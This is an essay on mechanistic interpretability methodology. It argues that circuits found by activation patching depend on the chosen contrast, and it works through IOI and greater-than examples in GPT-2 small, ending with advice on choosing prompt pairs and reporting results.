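### Does zero ablation avoid the choice?

Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation to anyone who wants to take that decision as given. This may suggest that zero ablation finds the whole circuit and the other methods find only parts of it. Zeroing does find things that a pair of prompts hides, such as the position connection in X-Proportion. But it makes a comparison too. In the earlier notation, where $f(c, v)$ is the output on clean prompt $c$ with a component's activation set to $v$, the score is

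$$f(c, h(c)) - f(c, 0)$$

Zero ablation gives a component a score of zero if its activation on the clean prompt is already zero. It therefore can't detect when a component contributes to the answer "Mary" by being inactive, as happens if the component would write "John" when active. Patching from a prompt that activates the component can detect this contribution.

Zero is also an arbitrary reference point, as two small networks illustrate. In both, a component passes a value to the output, which adds a constant to it. The signal $s$ is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt.

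| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Component's value | $s + 10$ | $s$ |
| Constant added at the output | 0 | 10 |
| Clean output | 11 | 11 |
| Output with the corrupted value patched in | 9 | 9 |
| Output with the component zeroed | 0 | 10 |

The two networks give the same output on every input, and patching from the corrupted prompt lowers that output by 2 in both. Zeroing lowers it by 11 in the first network and by 1 in the second. These results differ only because the networks store the constant 10 in different places. Where a model stores a constant is a fact about its weights that someone might want to know, but it has little to do with how the model distinguishes one prompt from another.

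The foil in a zero ablation is also vague, because zeroing doesn't specify how the model fails to say "Mary". It might say "John", "the", or nonsense. A specific foil picks out one of the many ways an event could have failed to happen, which Lipton calls "limited negation", a term he borrows from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel.

Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete list of the causes wouldn't help the owner much, because many of them also cause the car to run normally, and removing one might stop the engine. It is more useful to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Zeroing a component is like removing a cause from the complete list, because the model may also need that component to work normally.

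Zero ablation doesn't make a circuit independent of the prompts either. The researcher still has to choose prompts to run the model on, and zeroing components on English prompts won't reveal a component that is active only on Italian ones.

### Specific and general understanding

A researcher might still want to know how a model works on any input. Nanda distinguishes specific accounts, which explain a component on a narrow set of prompts, from general accounts, which should predict what it does on any prompt. A general account is not necessarily complete, meaning it may leave out something important about how the component does its job. Patching favours specific accounts because it requires a pair of similar prompts. Nanda considers the IOI work too specific, since the heads it identified could be doing something entirely different on other text.

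The account of induction heads comes closer to being general. Researchers described these heads as continuing repeated text, tested that description on sequences of random tokens, and related the heads to the model's behaviour across its training data. Critics objected that the heads also do fuzzier things, such as matching several previous tokens at once. The account is therefore incomplete, but still general.

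Nanda describes several ways to reach a general account. One is to read the algorithm from the weights, which requires no second prompt. This would settle everything about X-Proportion, but in a real language model, reading the weights usually means ignoring terms that look unimportant, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. A better test is to replace a component with a hand-written version and measure the model's performance on all kinds of text. Researchers can also study a component on random samples of training data, or check whether an account still holds for a wider range of prompts.

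Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) took the last approach with the IOI circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A common summary of the circuit is a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that repeat, and output the one left. This algorithm should fail when both names repeat, as in the prompts with an added middle sentence about Mary that Wang and colleagues had tried on the full model. Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit on prompts like these and on a version in which "Mary" appears three times, using 200 prompts of each kind.

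| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Answer appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Answer appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

When the prompt repeats "Mary" as well as "John", the full model still prefers the right name, but less strongly. The circuit hardly gets worse, so it performs much better than the model it is meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit is tested. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word whose own token feeds the duplicate-token heads, since ordinary IOI sentences have no second "Mary". The test ablates all other routes, including those from the extra "Mary", so the heads can signal only that "John" repeats. The circuit gets the answer right because this ablation removes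 the competing evidence. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do explain the model on the new prompts. They kept all 26 heads and added connections from the extra occurrences of "Mary". This raised the number of connections from 110 to 120 for two occurrences and to 130 for three. These circuits recovered about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively.

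This is good evidence that the heads have a role beyond ordinary IOI sentences. It is weaker evidence that two independent searches would find the same circuit, because the researchers began with the original circuit and added to it. They did check all the model's heads again with path patching, though, and found no important new name movers or S-inhibition heads. They also used the original search procedure throughout, so the result shows that the heads carry over to new clean prompts, but not that a search would find them under every contrast.

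A general account of what a model's components do doesn't determine a correct circuit for a task. Even if we knew what an induction head does on every input, whether it belongs in the IOI circuit would still depend on what the circuit has to explain. The head matters for how the model locates the repeated name, but hardly at all for why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John" when the name changes and the position stays the same.

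### Is a circuit then subjective?

If the circuit depends on the researcher's choice, it may seem to describe the researcher's interests more than the model. Lipton considers the same worry about explanation in general, since a cause that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. He answers that people who want different explanations of an event are asking different questions about it. The peasant and the official choose what to ask, but their choice doesn't affect whether there was a drought or whether the government had stored any food.

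Once a researcher has fixed the two prompts, the activation to copy and the metric, the model's weights determine the patching result, so anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same number. Results can also be stable when the details change. Mueller and colleagues repeated the S-inhibition experiment with their own sentences and obtained similar weights for position and name.

Choosing the right contrast doesn't let a researcher justify putting just any component in a circuit. If the output on the clean prompt is the same whatever value a component takes, then noising that component has no effect, whichever corrupted prompt supplies the value. A badly chosen contrast can, however, hide a component that the model uses.

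The objection is partly right, because fixing the contrast doesn't always determine a single circuit. The effect of each patch is a fact about the model, but a circuit is a selection based on many such effects, and different subgraphs can sometimes do the same job under the same contrast. The selection also depends on the search method and on how small the researcher wants the circuit to be. Whether a given circuit passes a given test is objective, but several circuits may pass it.

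A statement such as "head 5.5 is part of the IOI circuit" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a contrast. "Jane did well because she is good at chemistry" has the same problem. It may be a good explanation of why Jane did well in chemistry rather than biology, but a poor explanation of why she did better than John, who is also good at chemistry.

### Do the answers add up to one mechanism?

Van Fraassen doubts that contrastive answers can simply be combined. In his example of a fatal car accident, a carriage-builder blames a fault in the brakes and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the corner. The carriage-builder holds the street fixed and asks what would have happened with better brakes, while the planner holds the car fixed and asks what would have happened with a clear view. Each varies what the other holds fixed, and van Fraassen says one can't do both at once.

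A single description of the accident can still support both answers. It would include how far the driver could see, how quickly the car could stop, and how the two together led to the crash. From this, we could work out the effect of fixing the brakes, cutting the shrubs, or doing both. Similarly, a mechanism is an account from which we can derive what we should find with each contrast, rather than a collection of circuits from different contrasts.

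The earlier toy model, $Y = 3AP$, shows why collecting results from separate contrasts isn't enough. Changing only $A$ and then only $P$ identifies both components, but adding the two effects gives the wrong output for a prompt that changes both variables. We also need a contrast that changes both to see that the variables multiply.

Testing every combination is easy with two variables but quickly becomes impractical with real components, because a component's effect can depend on whether the rest of the model receives clean or corrupted input. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have $2^{26}$ combinations of clean and corrupted activations, or about 67 million, for each pair of prompts. Researchers must therefore propose a mechanism from a few experiments and test its predictions on others. The three-step IOI algorithm failed such a test because it gives no answer when both names repeat,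 while GPT-2 small still ranks the right one higher.

Adding more contrasts doesn't guarantee a complete account. In X-Proportion, an experimenter could compare every pair of strings, always copying activations between matching positions, and combine the resulting circuits. The combined circuit would still lack the connection that carries position. To find it, the experimenter would have to zero the connection, copy activations between different positions, or read the program.

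## How should the contrast be chosen and reported?

A hypothesis about a model's algorithm tells a researcher which variables the prompt pairs should change. It is best to choose and use the pairs in this order:

1. Write down the variables in the proposed algorithm. For IOI, these include which name repeats, where it first appears, and whether a name is due at all. Include variables that seem too obvious to study, since patching can't find the components for a variable that no pair changes.
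2. For each candidate pair, mark which variables change and which stay the same. Work this out from the prompts themselves, because published descriptions of IOI edits have sometimes got the position of the answer wrong.
3. Run the model on both prompts without patching, and check that it behaves as expected. When Mueller and colleagues test for variables, they discard every example where the model gets the original prompt or any of its corrupted versions wrong. GPT-2 small answers 92% of their IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of their multiple-choice questions, so there is little successful behaviour to trace in the second task. An ABC prompt has no right answer, so the check there is that the model has little preference between the two original names.
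4. Choose a metric that responds to the variable of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several, since this costs little compared with running the model. If the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, although it can't detect whether a name is due.
5. Patch with several pairs that separate the variables.
6. Test the whole circuit on prompts that vary all of its variables.

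### Pairs that predict different answers

In the best pairs for step 5, each variable would lead to a different output. Mueller and colleagues use such pairs for multiple-choice questions. They hypothesize that the model computes the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter.

Suppose the original question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. The corrupted version labels them Q, R, S and T, and the second is correct. If an activation from the corrupted run carries the correct option's position, the patched model should answer "B", the original question's second letter. If it carries the letter, the model should answer "R". If both questions used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would predict "B", so patching could not distinguish them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* also separates these parts of the task, using one set of corrupted prompts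 that swaps the correct option's symbol and another that swaps its content.

Specific predictions also make it easier for a hypothesis to fail. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If models do this, then running the model on 17 + 25 with the carry value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. They trained a method to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, and at the best layer the model gave the predicted answer 65% of the time. On easy science questions, the same method reached 84% for the position of the right option and 99% for its letter. The evidence for the carry is therefore much weaker, and an experiment that recorded only whether the answer changed might not have shown this.

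### Narrow contrasts for exploring, wide ones for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts when a researcher patches components one at a time to explore what they do, and wide contrasts when the researcher patches everything outside a proposed circuit at once to confirm it.

A narrow contrast leaves fewer explanations for an effect. In the "Nobel Peace" example, noising with random words identifies both the head and the neuron, but doesn't show which word each depends on. Replacing only "Peace" should change the neuron's activation but not the head's output, because the head copies "Nobel".

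Narrow contrasts also help with a weakness in each patching direction. Denoising tends to miss relevant components, because restoring one has little effect while the others it works with are still corrupted. If the prompts differ in only one respect, most of what the component depends on is already intact. Noising tends to pick out too many components, because it detects damage to anything the behaviour relies on, and a narrow contrast damages fewer components.

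However, a single narrow contrast is not enough. Changing only the name in an IOI sentence, for instance, hides most of what the induction heads do. In their list of corruptions, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names for "finding and confirming all relevant components". A researcher can reconcile this with their advice to explore narrowly by first noising with a wide contrast to get a list of candidates, then using several narrow ones to learn what each candidate tracks.

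Confirmation needs a wide contrast because the circuit has to work without relying on information from the rest of the model. If a variable is the same in both prompts, the components outside the circuit still carry its correct value, so the circuit can pass the test without representing that variable. For instance, dropping the previous-token heads from the IOI circuit does not lower the score when only S2 changes, but it should when all three names change.

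Here, a "wide" contrast varies every variable in the hypothesis, but not necessarily everything else about the prompt. ABC prompts are wide enough to test an explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, even though the next word should still be a name. Testing an explanation that also covers why the model predicts a name at all would require prompts where the next word shouldn't be a name.

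Controls can help rule out other explanations for a patch's effect, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. The first patches in activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. If the patch still works, the activations must carry something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. In that study, an effect is attributed to the circuit only if the original patch does better than both controls. The first control is unsuitable for testing whether the heads carry the rule itself, because if they do, a prompt with different tokens should work just as well, and its success would support the hypothesis.

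Repeating the search on fresh prompts shows which parts of the circuit are stable. In the Pythia copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 57% to 82% of the edges shared by all five word-frequency conditions appeared in all three repeat searches. Only 1% to 2% of the edges found in just one condition were stable across searches. Keeping only the edges found in most searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

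### A worked design: how does a model decide that a later year is wanted?

The researcher can't answer this question with the 01-prompts, because both prompts in each pair call for a later year. The hypothesis needs variables for both the start year and the rule the model applies to it, which might be "give a later number" or "repeat the number". Testing it therefore requires a pair whose prompts call for different rules.

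Swapping the verbs in "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" fails step 3 in GPT-2 small, which predicts later years for both verb orders. The swap could still work in a model that completes both sentences correctly. The researcher might then need a new metric, because the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested don't produce the last two digits of a year as a single token.

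The prompt "1732 is smaller than 17" changes the behaviour, since GPT-2 small repeats 32, but it also changes the wording, the length and the subject. An effect could come from any of these. To separate the rule from the wording, the researcher can add control prompts that change the wording but still lead to a later number. Hanna and colleagues found two such templates, which GPT-2 small handles with largely the same circuit as the original prompt.

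In this design, the model runs on "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the patched activations come from one of these prompts:

| Source of the activations | Expected answer | Wording | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1764 and ended in the year 17" | above 64 | changes | same |
| a price range from 1764 to 17… | above 64 | changes | same |
| "1764 is smaller than 17" | 64 | changes | changes |

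The prompts have different lengths, so most positions don't correspond. The researcher can patch at the last token, which is "17" in every prompt and is where the greater-than MLPs act. Patching a component that carries only the rule should have an effect when the patch comes from the third source, but not when it comes from the first two.

The start year also changes, from 32 to 64, so that the answer shows what the activation from the third source carried:

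| Answer after the patch | What the activation carried |
|---|---|
| above 32, mostly below 64 | neither variable |
| above 64 | the start year |
| 32 | the rule |
| 64 | both, or the finished answer |

The first two rows are easy to tell apart, because GPT-2 small gives more probability to the 15 to 20 years just after the start year. The usual probability difference would be a poor metric here, since it counts 32 the same as any other wrong answer. Comparing the probability of 32 with the total probability of later years is better.

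An answer of 32 could still be misleading. The attention heads in the greater-than circuit raise the score of the start year itself, so a patch that only damaged the later MLPs could leave 32 as the top answer, as if the rule had changed. Patching in the other direction helps to rule this out. If an activation from the year-span sentence makes the model continue "1732 is smaller than 17" with a number above 32, that activation has probably triggered the comparison, because damage is unlikely to create a preference for larger numbers. If the patch doesn't have this effect, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may need several components at once to make the comparison.

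The controls also can't match every change in wording. "1764 is smaller than 17" starts with a number, for example, and neither control does. A pair that differs in one word would be better, such as:

- "The war began in the year 1732. It ended in the year 17"
- "The war began in the year 1732. It started in the year 17"

The correct completion is a later year for the first prompt and 32 for the second. Using "began" in the first sentence avoids repeating "started", which could lead induction heads to copy 32 whatever the sentence means. The researcher would first have to check that GPT-2 small gives different answers to these two prompts. If it does, the final test should vary the start year and the rule together, across several templates.

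### Corruptions that keep the answer

Writing pairs by hand is slow, and software can now do some of it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library that finds, tests and applies circuits. It can also generate corrupted prompts, which it sorts by whether they are meant to change the answer:

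| Type | Edits | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing | swap a named entity, swap a word for another of the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom | finding a circuit |
| Answer-preserving | paraphrase, or add an irrelevant sentence | testing whether a circuit is robust |

CircuitKIT also automates part of step 3. Before a search, it checks whether the two prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the model answers correctly often enough, and whether the logit difference gives a usable signal. It then grades the dataset green, yellow or red.

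In the IOI position swap, which reverses the opening names, both prompts have the answer "Mary", yet Wang and colleagues made the model prefer "John" by patching the S-inhibition heads between them. This swap is a good test of Seth and colleagues' claim that an answer-preserving pair carries no discriminating signal for gradient-based attribution patching, and that using one to find a circuit amounts to comparing a prompt with itself.

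The answer stays the same because two changes cancel out. Let $q$ be the place that the S-inhibition heads signal to avoid, and $o$ the order of the opening names, each either 1 or −1. A simple model of the logit difference is

$$Y = 3qo$$

The clean prompt has $q = o = 1$ and the corrupted prompt has $q = o = -1$, so $Y = 3$ for both. Patching $q$ alone gives $Y = -3$, an effect of 6.

This example uses exact patching, but the claim is about gradient approximations. Edge attribution patching, the basic approximation, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient in the clean run. Here $q$ changes by 2 and the gradient is $3o = 3$, so the score is 6, the same as the true effect. CircuitKIT's recommended method averages the gradient along a straight path from the corrupted to the clean values. If $q$ and $o$ both move steadily from −1 to 1, the gradient $3o$ goes from −3 to 3 and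 averages zero. The same happens for $o$, so both variables score zero. The claim is wrong for the basic method but right for the recommended one, at least in this model. Activations in a real network don't follow such a simple path, so the recommended method might still find the S-inhibition heads, but exact patching is safer for pairs like this.

The choice of metric can also hide a patch's effect. In their circuit tests, Mueller and colleagues compare the logits of the original prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. For the position swap, both answers are "Mary", so this metric is zero whatever the patch does. Comparing the logits of "Mary" and "John" avoids this problem. CircuitKIT sensibly marks its faithfulness score as invalid when the gap between the clean and corrupted results is close to zero, as it is for the position swap under the first metric.

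Sorting pairs by their answers also doesn't replace step 2, because two IOI edits can both change the answer when only one of them changes the position. An entity swap can also leave the answer the same, as when "Alice" replaces "John" throughout the sentence.

### Reporting the result

Researchers should also report what replaced the activations outside the circuit. Seth and colleagues tested an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that scored 1.00 when those activations came from corrupted prompts, but 0.217 when they were set to zero. If the search for the circuit and the final test used different contrasts, researchers should report both.

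One sentence can hold the essential information:

> In [model], this circuit preserves [share] of [behaviour], measured by [metric], when we [noise or denoise] [components] using prompts that change [what varies] but keep [what stays fixed].

For the IOI circuit, this becomes:

> In GPT-2 small, these 26 attention heads preserve 87% of the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name in IOI sentences when we replace every other head's output with its average over a set of comparison prompts. The comparison prompts keep the sentence template but change all the names and remove the repetition.

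For the greater-than circuit:

> In year-span sentences, GPT-2 small prefers years above the start year. This circuit preserves 89% of that preference, measured by the probability difference, when we replace the activations on all other connections with those from corrupted prompts. The corrupted prompts change the start year's last two digits to 01 but keep the noun, the century and the "from … to" wording.
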